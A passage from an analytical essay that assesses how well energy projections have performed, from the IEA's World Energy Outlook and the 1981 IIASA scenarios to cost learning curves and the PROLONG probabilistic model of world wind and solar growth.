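The WEO did much better on total energy use. Lopez and colleagues judge its projections of primary and final energy demand largely accurate. Pielke uses their data and reaches the same conclusion for scenarios that follow current policy.

Demand, however, is easier to project than the energy mix. World energy use has risen in nearly a straight line, interrupted only by the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so simply extending the past trend might have worked about as well. Demand changes slowly because it depends on population, income and a huge stock of buildings and machines, while the mix depends on which new source is slightly cheaper or better supported, and that can change within a few years.

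The 2006 to 2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal-fired generation. The IEA had cut that projection substantially by 2010, and cut it considerably further between 2020 and 2022. Pielke links the earlier figures to a wider belief among energy modellers at the time that the world was returning to coal.

Nuclear power has trailed every normative scenario that the IEA has published since 2010. Sven Teske concludes in *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a review of the editions from 2000 to 2020, that they overestimated the role of nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and burying it). Teske previously led Greenpeace's scenario work, which competed with the IEA's, but his result for nuclear power agrees with Pielke's.

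The nuclear and solar errors in the normative scenarios may be connected. Each scenario has to reach its climate goal, so if the model limits solar, other low-carbon sources have to fill the gap. The shortfall in nuclear power would then result partly from assuming too little solar. It is also partly a missed target, because governments did not adopt the policies in the scenarios.

### The dispute over the 1981 IIASA scenarios

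Long before solar power mattered, critics were arguing about how much of an energy model's results came from the model itself. IIASA's 1981 scenarios came out of a seven-year study that cost $6.5 million and involved more than 140 scientists. The team divided the world into seven regions and linked three computer models. The first, MEDEE-2, turned assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles into energy demand. MESSAGE then found the cheapest supply, given costs, resources and maximum rates of construction, and IMPACT calculated the investment required. The published diagram showed the results feeding back to the start, so that the analysts could repeat the cycle until everything was consistent.

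Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models and wrote a critique of them, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983). He reconstructed the energy supply projections directly from the input assumptions, mostly with simple arithmetic, and got nearly the published figures, which showed that the models had added almost nothing. The results were also very sensitive to small changes. For example, the large contribution of fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, depended on a 2% cost advantage that began 25 years into the future. One of the IIASA study's conclusions implied building a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years.

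Wolf Häfele, who led the study, and Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), accusing Keepin of a "colossal" misunderstanding. They distinguished three uses of models: predicting from known laws, as in physics; extending short-term trends, as in econometrics; and, as in their own study, checking that a picture of a possible future is consistent. They agreed that linear programming models switch from one energy source to another for the slightest advantage, and that the team had never formally closed the loop between the models. The analysts had filled the gaps with their own judgement, which Häfele and Rogner considered a virtue.

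They also reran one of Keepin's tests. Keepin had claimed that nuclear power would disappear from North America's electricity supply in the Low scenario if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal mining rose by 7%. Häfele and Rogner put those changes into MESSAGE and got the following results for 2030, in gigawatts of average output:

| Source | Original scenario | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
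| Coal | 52 | 382 |
| Conventional nuclear reactors | 190 | 123 |
| Fast breeder reactors | 301 | 37 |

Nuclear power did not disappear, so Keepin's claim was wrong as stated. Häfele and Rogner also showed that Keepin's coal limit was really almost 40% higher by 2030. But their rerun largely supports Keepin's main point. Raising one cost by 16% and slightly changing one limit cut nuclear output by two-thirds and breeder output by almost nine-tenths, and nobody in 1981 could know the cost of a reactor in 2030 to within 16%.

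The outcome partly supports both sides' arguments. Schrattenholzer found that the Low scenario matched total energy use well up to 1990, and it has continued to do so. Its regional figures for 2020 add up to about 560 exajoules. Working back from the 600 exajoules of 2025 at the decade's average growth gives almost exactly the same number for actual use, though the accounting rules of 1981 would make that number somewhat higher. The High scenario projected about 830 exajoules for 2020.

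The supply projections were much less accurate. The Low scenario projected far too much nuclear power. It also projected that oil use would level off after 2010 because the world would be making large amounts of liquid fuel from coal, an industry that is still small. Schrattenholzer points out that Marchetti's substitution model suggested nuclear power's early growth was faster than any other source had sustained, and that IIASA's scenario team did not take this warning seriously enough.

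### Whether scenarios can be scored

The usual reply to such comparisons is that a scenario isn't a forecast. The IEA says this about the WEO, and the word has had that meaning from the start. Herman Kahn, whose group at the RAND Corporation introduced the term in the 1960s, said they chose it to make the concept less glamorous, and that a scenario need not reflect the real world at all.

The reply is sound for normative scenarios, since a missed target is not a forecasting error. But the mix in the net-zero scenario may not have been a sensible way to reach the goal. Solar nearly reached the scenario's 2040 peak in 2025, without net-zero policies in most of the world, which suggests that the model undervalued solar.

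A policy scenario projects the energy mix that will follow if policies develop as assumed. Governments strengthened their support for solar more than the IEA assumed, so part of the gap between the New Policies Scenario and what happened comes from the policy assumptions rather than the model. Simple comparisons like Hoekstra's can't show how large that part is. Measuring it would require rerunning the old model with the policies that governments actually adopted.

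But the defence gets weaker each time the same error recurs. An assumption that has been wrong in the same direction for 20 years is a bad basis for planning, and people do plan with these figures. Creutzig notes that researchers often use IEA scenarios to calibrate the scenarios that inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Pielke accepts that scenarios aren't predictions but argues that they must be plausible to be useful, so their makers should compare them with events and correct them. Scenario makers also take credit when their numbers turn out well. Nakicenovic cited the "good track record" of IIASA's Low scenario, which only makes sense if a bad record would have counted against it.

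Besides saying that its scenarios were conditional, the IEA defended the 2018 edition by arguing that continued exponential growth was unlikely. Annual solar additions had been growing by 27% a year, and at that rate they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, which the IEA thought would far exceed any past level of power plant construction. It warned that without stronger policies the market might stagnate or decline.

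If annual solar additions had grown 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017, they would have reached 656 GW in 2025. The IEA counted 605 GW, so the extrapolation it argued against was only 8% too high after eight years, while its own central scenario was too low by a factor of about six. The IEA could still be right about 2030. Additions would have to reach about 830 GW in 2026 to stay on the 27% line, but SolarPower Europe expects them to fall that year.

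## Extrapolating costs, and what that says about deployment

Outdated solar costs were one suspected reason for the flat projections in the *World Energy Outlook*. Analysts can extrapolate costs without an energy model, and such forecasts have a better record than most projections of shares. But they are often published with deployment paths, which rest on very different evidence.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

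Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes, holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production, z, is everything made so far. If the cost was c₀ when cumulative production was z₀, then

c = c₀ · (z/z₀)^(−ω)

The exponent ω sets the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−ω), which is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an ω of 0.322. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. After ten doublings, or about a million panels, it will cost $11.

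Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

c(t) = c₀ · exp(−μt)

Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% learning rate lowers the cost by 7.2% a year, and Moore's law gives the same fall with a suitable μ. If growth slows so that a doubling takes ten years, Wright's law gives a fall of only 2.2% a year, while Moore's law still gives 7.2%. On an S-curve, the two laws therefore agree for much of the rise and diverge as the market fills up.

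Lafond, Bailey and colleagues compared hindcasts from Wright's law and Moore's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one forecast was too high or too low, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

### From a trend to a range of probabilities

A trend gives one number for each future year. To attach probabilities to it, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

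yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly fall and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each forecast starts from the latest cost, so every shock has a permanent effect, whereas in an ordinary regression a bad year is a temporary departure from a fixed line.

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and also because the analyst has estimated μ from limited data and repeats the same error every year. If the estimate uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error at a horizon of τ years is roughly

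K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in μ. The typical error grows with the square root of the horizon at first, and almost in proportion to the horizon once τ is much larger than m.

Farmer and Lafond also found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which widens the range further. They applied the full method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with a K of 0.15. Putting those values into their formula gives:

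| Years ahead | Median price, as a percentage of 2013 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67–122% |
| 5 | 61% | 24–153% |
| 10 | 37% | 9–153% |
| 17 (2030) | 18% | 2–138% |

The median forecast for solar panels in 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, but there is a 5% chance that they will cost at least as much as in 2013.

The same method can estimate the probability that one technology will become cheaper than another by a given date. Farmer and Lafond consider a hypothetical competitor that initially costs a third as much as solar and whose cost stays exactly constant. Their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, a 50% chance after 11 and a 90% chance after about 32. Even with a steady trend and three decades of data, the date when solar becomes cheaper is uncertain by decades.

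### Hindcasts and expert estimates

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each used only the five most recent yearly cost changes and extended up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast, but few of the data series were long enough to check.

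This test is much broader than most energy projections get, but two choices made it easier to pass. The first was the value of the parameter for how strongly shocks carry over. Farmer and Lafond set it at 0.63 to match the errors they observed. Estimating it directly from the cost data gave about 0.25, which would have made the ranges too narrow.

The second is the selection of technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear improvement over the full record. One was nuclear power, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known to leave it out. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence that cost trends persist among technologies that do improve, but weaker evidence about a technology whose trend is still new.

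The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested experts' estimates and extrapolations from both laws, made in various past years, against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The extrapolated ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it, but almost every forecast from both methods underestimated how far costs would fall. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the extrapolations did, which suggests that the experts were overconfident.

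Social pressure may explain some of the experts' caution. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar has already achieved this. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that emerging technologies often have no cost data to extrapolate, so experts are still needed for these.

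### Forecast costs and assumed deployment

The best-known application to the energy transition is by Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They used a random-walk version of Wright's law, in which the yearly change in log cost is −ω times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. From past data they estimated these values:

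| Technology | Cost in 2020 | ω | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $57 per MWh | 0.319 | 20% |
| Wind | $41 per MWh | 0.194 | 13% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | $310 per kWh of storage | 0.342 or 0.421 | 21% or 25% |

(The supplement gives one exponent for batteries in its text and another in its table.)

To turn this into a forecast for a particular year, they needed to know how much the world would have produced by then. They did not forecast this. They wrote three scenarios in which each technology follows an S-curve, and chose the initial growth rate and the maximum share themselves:

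| | No Transition | Slow Transition | Fast Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, initial growth per year | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Wind, initial growth per year | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Solar, maximum share of generation | 28% | 56% | 60% |
| Wind, maximum share of generation | 28% | 26% | 30% |

In the Fast Transition scenario, solar, wind and batteries expand rapidly for about a decade, and then their growth slows to 2% a year by 2040, the assumed growth rate of the whole energy system. Fossil fuels are nearly gone by around 2050.

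Way and colleagues simulated many possible cost paths for each scenario and added up the spending. They found about an 80% chance that the Fast Transition would be cheaper than No Transition, with expected savings of $5 trillion to $15 trillion. This is the probability that the fast path would save money if the world followed it. They did not estimate how likely the world is to follow it, writing that "we only forecast costs conditioned on deployment".

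Their hindcasts have the same limitation. For each past year, they estimated ω from earlier data and then used the deployment that actually followed. Most of the later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. This supports the link from production to cost, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have forecast the production.

### Costs and deployment up to 2025

Solar panels have become cheaper much faster than either law implied. Capacity grew from 229 GW at the end of 2015 to about 1,880 GW at the end of 2024, or three doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, the price should have halved. Moore's law at 10% a year would have given a fall of about 60%, but the actual fall was 90%. Restarting Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast in 2015 with the same settings gives a 95% range for 2024 that bottoms out at 11% of the 2015 price, so the actual price was just below it.

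One miss at the edge of a 95% range doesn't discredit the method, but the error is in the same direction as in nearly every forecast Meng and colleagues studied. Some of the fall could also be temporary, since manufacturers may sell below cost when they have built too many factories.

Solar deployment has closely followed the Fast Transition scenario so far. Ember's figures imply that solar generation grew by an average of 28% a year between 2022 and 2025, the same rate the scenario assumes. Keeping this up will be difficult, because repeating the record additions of 2025 would expand capacity by only about 22%.

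Wind has fallen behind. At 15% growth, it would have added about 375 TWh in 2025, but it added only 205 TWh. Poor winds explain some of the shortfall, but capacity has also grown by only about 12% a year since 2015.

Grid batteries are ahead of the scenario, at least in yearly additions. Way and colleagues started from 50 GWh in 2020 and assumed growth of 60% a year, which implies about 200 GWh of new batteries in 2025. The batteries actually installed that year could shift about 14% of the year's new solar generation, which corresponds to roughly 240 GWh at one full cycle a day.

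After five years, the assumed path was about right for solar, too high for wind and somewhat low for batteries. This is a respectable result, but the assumed growth rates were close to recent trends, and continuing a trend for five years is the easiest part of projecting an S-curve. Solar supplied less than 9% of electricity in 2025, so its assumed ceiling of 60% remains untested.

### Objections to the cost forecasts

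Production and costs affect each other. Wright's law is often read as saying that production lowers costs, but lower costs also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better. Suppose research alone lowered the cost by 10% a year and sales rose in response. Costs plotted against cumulative production would still form a neat Wright's law curve, even though making more panels had done nothing to lower them.

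Way and colleagues accept that production doesn't directly cause costs to fall, and treat it as a measurable stand-in for effort and research. They also repeated the analysis using Moore's law, which assumes costs fall regardless of production, and reached similar conclusions. This is a good defence of their estimate of total savings, but causation matters more for their policy argument that faster deployment lowers costs sooner. If Moore's law is closer to the truth, a country that delays deployment will still get cheaper panels.

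Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. But they argue that the costs of solar, wind and batteries have fallen steadily for decades, and that such rates of decline tend to persist.

This reply is weaker for electrolysers, the machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which the Fast Transition needs in large numbers. For the older alkaline type, the recent data gave an exponent slightly below zero, meaning that costs did not fall as production grew. Way and colleagues used a newer type, with an estimated learning rate of about 9% and a wide margin of error. They chose it partly because it can follow variable solar and wind output, but a forecaster who used the alkaline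 data would have projected flat costs.

Gambhir suggested to Quartz that solar prices could hit a floor, and the same article reports that the soaring cost of polysilicon had pushed them up slightly in early 2021. Floors are possible, but modellers have been bad at predicting them. Way and colleagues list the minimum costs that energy models have assumed for complete solar systems. One minimum, published in 2017, was $1,995 per kilowatt, when the actual average was already $1,432.

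Cheaper panels also don't make the rest of a solar plant cheaper. Farmer and Lafond forecast only the cost of panels, and they note that the plant's other costs had fallen more slowly. Way and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting the cost of the electricity, which includes construction, financing and maintenance. The cost of a complete system still fell from about $4,000 per kilowatt in 2011 to $883 in 2020.

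Even the full cost of a solar plant leaves out the cost of delivering power after sunset. Way and colleagues add the costs of batteries, hydrogen-based fuels and stronger grids separately. In their Fast Transition scenario, annual grid spending reaches $670 billion in 2050, compared with $530 billion in No Transition. They had too little historical data to forecast grid costs, so they assumed that unit costs would stay at today's level. The well-tested method therefore doesn't cover a large part of what determines solar's eventual share.

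### From costs to shares

Under Wright's law, costs are not very sensitive to deployment. An analyst who underestimates solar's cumulative production by half will overestimate its cost by only 25%, an error that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in costs.

An accurate cost forecast is little evidence for the deployment path behind it, as the scenarios for 2025 show. Suppose solar output had been growing by 30% a year up to 2020. If it then grows by 28% a year, Wright's law predicts that the median cost will fall from $57 to about $38 per MWh by 2025. If it grows by 12% a year, as in No Transition, the predicted cost is about $42. Solar generates almost twice as much electricity in the first case, but the cost is only about a tenth lower, so a forecaster could have been nearly right about cost with either path.

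Predicting deployment from costs requires a separate theory of how buyers, grids and governments respond to prices, which neither law provides. Over the past decade, solar panels became far cheaper than the trends implied, yet solar capacity grew by an average of 26% a year, slightly slower than the 29% of 2015. Growth might have slowed much more without the extra price fall, but nobody could have predicted the actual rate from the price. Nuclear power expanded rapidly in the 1970s without a comparable fall in cost. Quartz reports that the adoption of renewables has lagged behind their falling costs because of climate politics and opposition from established energy companies.

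Way and colleagues make one rough projection of shares. They write that at current rates, wind and solar should supply half of the world's electricity in about 12 years, or around 2034. Their combined share was 17.3% in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 12.5% a year to meet that date. Wind and solar output grew by 18% in 2025, much faster than demand, so the date is still plausible. But the projection only extrapolates growth, so the thousands of successful cost hindcasts don't make it more reliable.

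The cost record is more useful for checking a projection's assumptions. Decades of data on panel costs count against a scenario in which solar stalls because panels stop getting cheaper, but they have almost no bearing on one in which it stalls because grids can't absorb the midday output.

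## Projecting world growth from national histories

In some countries, solar and wind power have run into low midday prices, congested grids and local opposition. These countries are further along their S-curves than the world as a whole, so their records may show how growth slows. Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and their colleagues have based a series of studies on this idea. The latest gives probabilities for the world's wind and solar shares up to 2050.

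### Peak growth rates in 60 countries

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to the 60 largest national electricity systems, which produce about 95% of the world's electricity. It measured the steepest slope of each curve, G = kL/4 for a logistic curve, as a percentage of the country's total electricity supply. It did not try to estimate ceilings. Jewell explains in Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* that nobody knows when or at what level wind and solar will saturate.

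This slope is hard to estimate before the inflection point. For the three solar curves drawn earlier, with ceilings of 20%, 40% and 80%, G ranges from 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Cherp and colleagues therefore counted only countries whose latest output was more than half of the fitted ceiling, and most countries for which they could fit a curve passed this test. The table combines their results with the national examples in the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, which the group wrote for a wider audience.

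| Yearly growth, as a percentage of electricity supply | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Average national peak | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Fast large country | UK, 1.5% | Japan, 1.1% |
| Fast small country | Ireland, 2.6% | Chile, 1.8% |
| World growth exceeded in half of 1.5°C scenarios | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Countries that adopted wind and solar later did not reach higher peak growth rates, and for solar their peak rates seemed to be lower. The group's explanation is that whatever delayed adoption, such as weak institutions or strong fossil fuel interests, also slows growth afterwards. They concluded that climate scenarios tend to overestimate how fast wind and solar can grow.

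This has held up for wind but not for solar. In 2025 the world added wind generation equal to 0.6% of its electricity supply. It added solar generation equal to 2.0%, a faster rate than Chile's peak. One year can be unusual, but solar's average for 2023 to 2025 was just over 1.5% a year, well above Japan's peak.

### Peaks that kept rising

Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues challenged the 2021 study in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (2024). Baumgärtner's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), sets out the tests in full. The 2021 study used data up to 2019, so Baumgärtner checked the fitted peaks against two or three more years of data for 17 countries for solar and 27 for wind, all supposedly past their fastest growth. In all but three cases, the highest three-year average was by then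 above the fitted peak. The highest observed rates were 3.3% for solar and 4.4% for wind.

A three-year maximum will sometimes exceed a smooth curve by chance. But the 2019 figures lay close to the fitted peaks, so chance doesn't explain why nearly all the later figures were higher.

Baumgärtner attributes the error partly to the rule for choosing countries, which tends to select those in a lull in growth. A logistic fit made during a lull gives a low ceiling, so the country counts as mature and contributes a low peak. When growth resumes, the fitted ceiling jumps and the country drops out of the sample. Finland counted as mature before 2010, immature from 2011 to 2017 and mature again from 2018. China moved in and out of the sample between 2007 and 2014.

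Applying the same procedure to mobile phones shows how large the error can become. With data up to the early 1990s, the estimated median national peak was about 1% of the population a year. It rose to about 4% with data up to 1998, 10% with data up to 2000, and finally 13.3%. Phones are easier to adopt than power plants, so wind and solar need not repeat this. But a forecaster in 1993 would have had no reason to doubt the estimates, which had been stable for several years.

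### Steady growth in pulses

The group's later work treats lulls as a normal part of growth. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, find that national growth starts erratically, takes off and then accelerates only briefly, until the source supplies about 3% of electricity. Growth then stays roughly steady for a long period, with pulses that speed up and slow down, often because policy changes. The average rate in this period, which they call the cruising speed, is about 0.7 percentage points a year, slower than the first growth peak. It varies a lot between countries, with the middle half of countries ranging from 0.4 to 1.5 points for wind and from 0.3 to 1.9 for solar.

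World solar passed a 3% share by 2020 and kept accelerating, with its yearly gain rising from about half a percentage point in 2021 to 1.8 points in 2025. This can happen even if every country follows the national pattern. Imagine ten countries of equal size, with one taking off each year and then gaining a steady one point a year. The world share rises by 0.1 points in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 1.0 in the tenth, although no country accelerates after its take-off.

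In this example, world growth stops accelerating when it reaches the national rate. Growth in the world share is roughly an average of national growth rates, so it can't exceed the fastest country's rate in the same year. *Rethinking S-curves* goes further and calls peak growth in the front-runners a reliable upper bound for the world. Using that bound as a forecast assumes that later countries won't grow faster than the front-runners did. The peak solar growth rates measured up to 2019 would have been a poor bound, since world growth exceeded Chile's peak within six years.

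### How PROLONG turns national data into a world projection

Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, turned these findings into a forecasting model called PROLONG. It works in six steps:

1. **Find each country's take-off.** A statistical test looks for the year in which growth turned from erratic to sustained, and the analysts discard earlier data. The median take-off came at 0.8% of electricity for onshore wind and 1% for solar. By 2023, wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90.
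2. **Fit a logistic curve to each country.** This gives the growth constant k and, for countries past half of their fitted ceiling, the peak rate G.
3. **Simulate 13,000 worlds for each technology.** Each world has 150 countries, scaled to the sizes of real ones, with different take-off years and random disturbances. National growth follows either a logistic curve or a double-logistic curve, which is the sum of two:

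   y(t) = L₁/(1 + exp(−k₁(t − t₁))) + L₂/(1 + exp(−k₂(t − t₂)))

If the second midpoint, t₂, comes well after the first, growth slows and then picks up again. The analysts cut off each simulated history at various dates and fit logistic curves to the remaining national data. They record the medians and quartiles of k and G, the number of mature countries and those countries' share of the world market. They then train random forests, which are large sets of decision trees each fitted to a different random sample of the data, to predict the k and G of the complete world curve from these early national figures. The spread among the simulated outcomes provides the probabilities. When the analysts enter the real national data, the forests return a range of values for the world's k and G. Each pair defines a logistic curve, which the analysts draw through the latest world share.

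The simulations address a shortage of data. Solar power has only one world history, and it is unfinished, so nobody can learn from it how early national growth relates to the final outcome. In the simulated worlds, the outcome is always known. But the forests can only learn relationships that the simulations contain, and these depend on the range of curves, take-off dates and disturbances that the analysts chose.

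The last step also brings back the ceiling that the method was meant to avoid. Once k and G are fixed, the ceiling has to be

L = 4G/k

Jakhmola and colleagues call this ceiling only indicative. If the estimate of G is 20% too low and the estimate of k is 20% too high, the ceiling will be a third too low. However, their median projection for solar almost reaches this ceiling by 2050. The median that year is 20.8%, and the logistic curve they use to represent the median projection levels off at 21%.

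### The hindcast from 2015

To test PROLONG, Jakhmola and colleagues gave it data only up to 2015 and compared its projections for 2023 with the outcome. They did the same with exponential and logistic curves fitted directly to world data:

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| PROLONG, middle 50% of outcomes | 7.1–8.8% | 3.6–6.3% |
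| Exponential fit | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic fit | 5% | 1.5% |

PROLONG's medians were about 11% too high for wind and 9% too low for solar, which is very good for an eight-year projection. The exponential fits were too high by factors of about two, and the logistic fit for solar was too low by a factor of 3.5. PROLONG's medians were also closer to the outcome than the IEA's central scenarios published in the same years.

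Fits to the whole world history are rather weak baselines, though. Solar capacity grew by 29% in 2015. If solar generation had kept growing at that rate while demand grew by 2.8% a year, solar's share would have reached about 6.6% in 2023. That is 24% too high, so PROLONG still does better, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. Another simple method, taking the geometric mean of the exponential and logistic fits, gives 8.1% for wind and 4.2% for solar. These projections are only somewhat worse than PROLONG's, although nobody in 2015 had a particular reason to choose this method.

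The group repeated the exercise for three technologies that have largely finished spreading: nuclear power from 1964 to 1990, combined-cycle gas turbines from 1987 to 2020, and mobile phones from 2002 to 2020. (A combined-cycle plant uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine.) PROLONG had smaller errors and less bias than the world curve fits in all three cases. It also did better than the sum of separate logistic fits for each country.

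The error score is the forecast error divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast that is two-thirds too high scores 0.5, and one that is three times the outcome scores 1. For wind and solar, PROLONG typically scored below 0.5 at horizons of 1 to 30 years, while the simple fits often scored above 1. PROLONG was therefore much more accurate than the alternatives tested, but a score just under 0.5 is still a large error.

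The test technologies are a sensible mix, since nuclear plants and gas turbines depend heavily on policy and phones mostly on the market. But all three spread widely, so the tests don't show what PROLONG would project for a technology that takes off in a few countries and then fails.

### Projections for 2030 and 2050

PROLONG's projections start from data for 2023 and give these shares of world electricity:

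| | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, 2030 | 11.5% | 12.6% | 13.4% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Onshore wind, 2050 | 16.1% | 20.5% | 25.6% | 33.7% | 47.1% |
| Solar, 2030 | 8.5% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| Solar, 2050 | 9.8% | 14.5% | 20.8% | 28.9% | 46.5% |

PROLONG's medians are close to those of scenarios that limit warming to 2°C. The IEA's outlooks long underestimated solar, but its Stated Policies Scenario for solar is now above PROLONG's 75th percentile.

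Ember published its full figures for 2025 in April 2026, a month after the journal accepted the paper, so they are a fair first test. Solar's share was 8.7%, already above the 5th percentile for 2030, while the curve representing the median projection gives about 7.2% for 2025. For onshore wind, the corresponding curve gives about 8.7%, but all wind, including offshore, supplied only 8.5%. Jakhmola and colleagues say that industry forecasts are usually better than PROLONG at horizons under five years, so a miss after two years isn't decisive.

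The projections for 2030 are a stronger test. Argus Media reports that world electricity demand grew by 2.8% in 2025. At that rate, it would reach about 36,500 TWh in 2030. If solar generation grows by 600 TWh a year, slightly less than the 636 TWh added in 2025, it will reach 5,778 TWh, or 15.8% of demand. This is above the projections' 75th percentile of 14.8%, and would remain so unless demand grew by more than about 4% a year. For solar to reach only the median of 12.3%, yearly additions would have to average about 340 TWh, little more than half the 2025 figure.

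Wind, by contrast, has been growing too slowly to reach the projected median of 13.4% in 2030. Even if all of today's wind power were onshore, generation would have to rise by about 435 TWh a year to get there. It rose by 205 TWh in 2025, and the largest annual rise on record is 265 TWh. Repeating that record every year would give 11.1% in 2030, below the 5th percentile.

That comparison may slightly understate wind, because low wind speeds reduced output in 2025 and many new turbines had not yet run for a full year. A gigawatt of wind capacity generates about 2.1 TWh a year, so if the world kept building 167 GW a year, as it did in 2025, annual generation would grow by about 350 TWh each year. Wind would then reach about 12.2% in 2030, still below the 25th percentile even with offshore wind included.

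PROLONG's projections for 2030 look too low for solar and too high for wind, the same directions as its errors in the hindcast. One possible reason is that the method assumes growth works in broadly similar ways in early and late adopters. Early adopters bought solar panels at several times today's price, so their growth may have slowed at lower shares than it would in later adopters. Wind turbines have not become as much cheaper, and good sites and local consent are harder to find as more turbines are built.

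More than 130 countries have pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues put this near the 95th percentile of their projections. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, Jewell says it would need "everything to go extremely well in all countries". The group translates the pledge into shares of 19% for solar and 16% for onshore wind. On the demand assumption used above, solar generation would have to rise by about 830 TWh a year, 30% more than it rose in 2025. The wind share would be much harder to reach, because wind generation would have to rise by about 625 TWh a year, three times its 2025 increase.

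### The weight of China

Solar generation rose by 336 TWh in China in 2025 and by about 300 TWh in all other countries combined, according to Ember figures reported by Zawya (2026). If China added nothing more and the other countries kept adding about 300 TWh a year, solar would reach about 11.7% in 2030. PROLONG's median of 12.3% is therefore close to the share solar would reach if growth in China nearly stopped.

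PROLONG partly accounts for country size, because the simulated countries differ in size and the forests use the market share of the mature countries. But its main inputs are medians and quartiles of national growth rates, which count China and Estonia equally. If China grows unusually fast, the world total changes a great deal but these inputs barely change.

Giving China its full weight could make projections too high. Such a method would have projected very fast growth from the record years of 2023 to 2025, and would be badly wrong if Chinese policy changed. Jakhmola and colleagues consider the future of China's record growth uncertain and suggest modelling China, the EU, India and the US separately. That seems sensible, but each projection would then rest on a single history again.

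### Choosing a method after seeing the results

Jakhmola and colleagues trained three versions of PROLONG for each technology, using simulated worlds in which the national curves were logistic, double-logistic or a mixture of the two. They kept whichever version did best in the hindcasts. The reported accuracy for 2023 therefore partly reflects that choice, and a forecaster in 2015 would not have known which version to use.

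Baumgärtner points out that only the first test on a set of data is independent, because after that the results influence which model the researcher keeps. Suppose three methods each have an even chance of coming within 10% of the outcome. If their errors are independent, the best of the three will do so seven times out of eight. The versions of PROLONG are closely related, so the effect is probably much smaller for them. Choosing the best version also can't explain most of PROLONG's advantage for solar, where the exponential and logistic fits both missed by a factor of more than two. For wind, the logistic fit missed by a factor of only 1.4, so the choice of version could matter more.

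The problem of hindsight is harder to measure. The idea of growth pulses came from national data that include the years after 2015. In 2015 many analysts, including Hansen and colleagues, mistook the slowdown in Europe for the start of saturation, and the double-logistic curve corrects that mistake using what was learned later.

Baumgärtner recommends splitting the data into three parts: one to fit the models, one to choose among them, and one to test the chosen model once at the end. The histories of world wind and solar power are too short for this. The alternative is to publish a projection and wait to see how accurate it is. PROLONG has published fixed percentiles for 2030, which can be checked then.

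### Breaks with the past

Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that PROLONG cannot predict sudden changes, such as geopolitical upheavals, because it relies on past trends. Fulghum and colleagues count two major shocks to fossil fuel supply in four years: Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the US and Israeli war with Iran. Such shocks can speed up the growth of renewables by making imported fuel expensive or risky, but they can also raise interest rates and divert public money.

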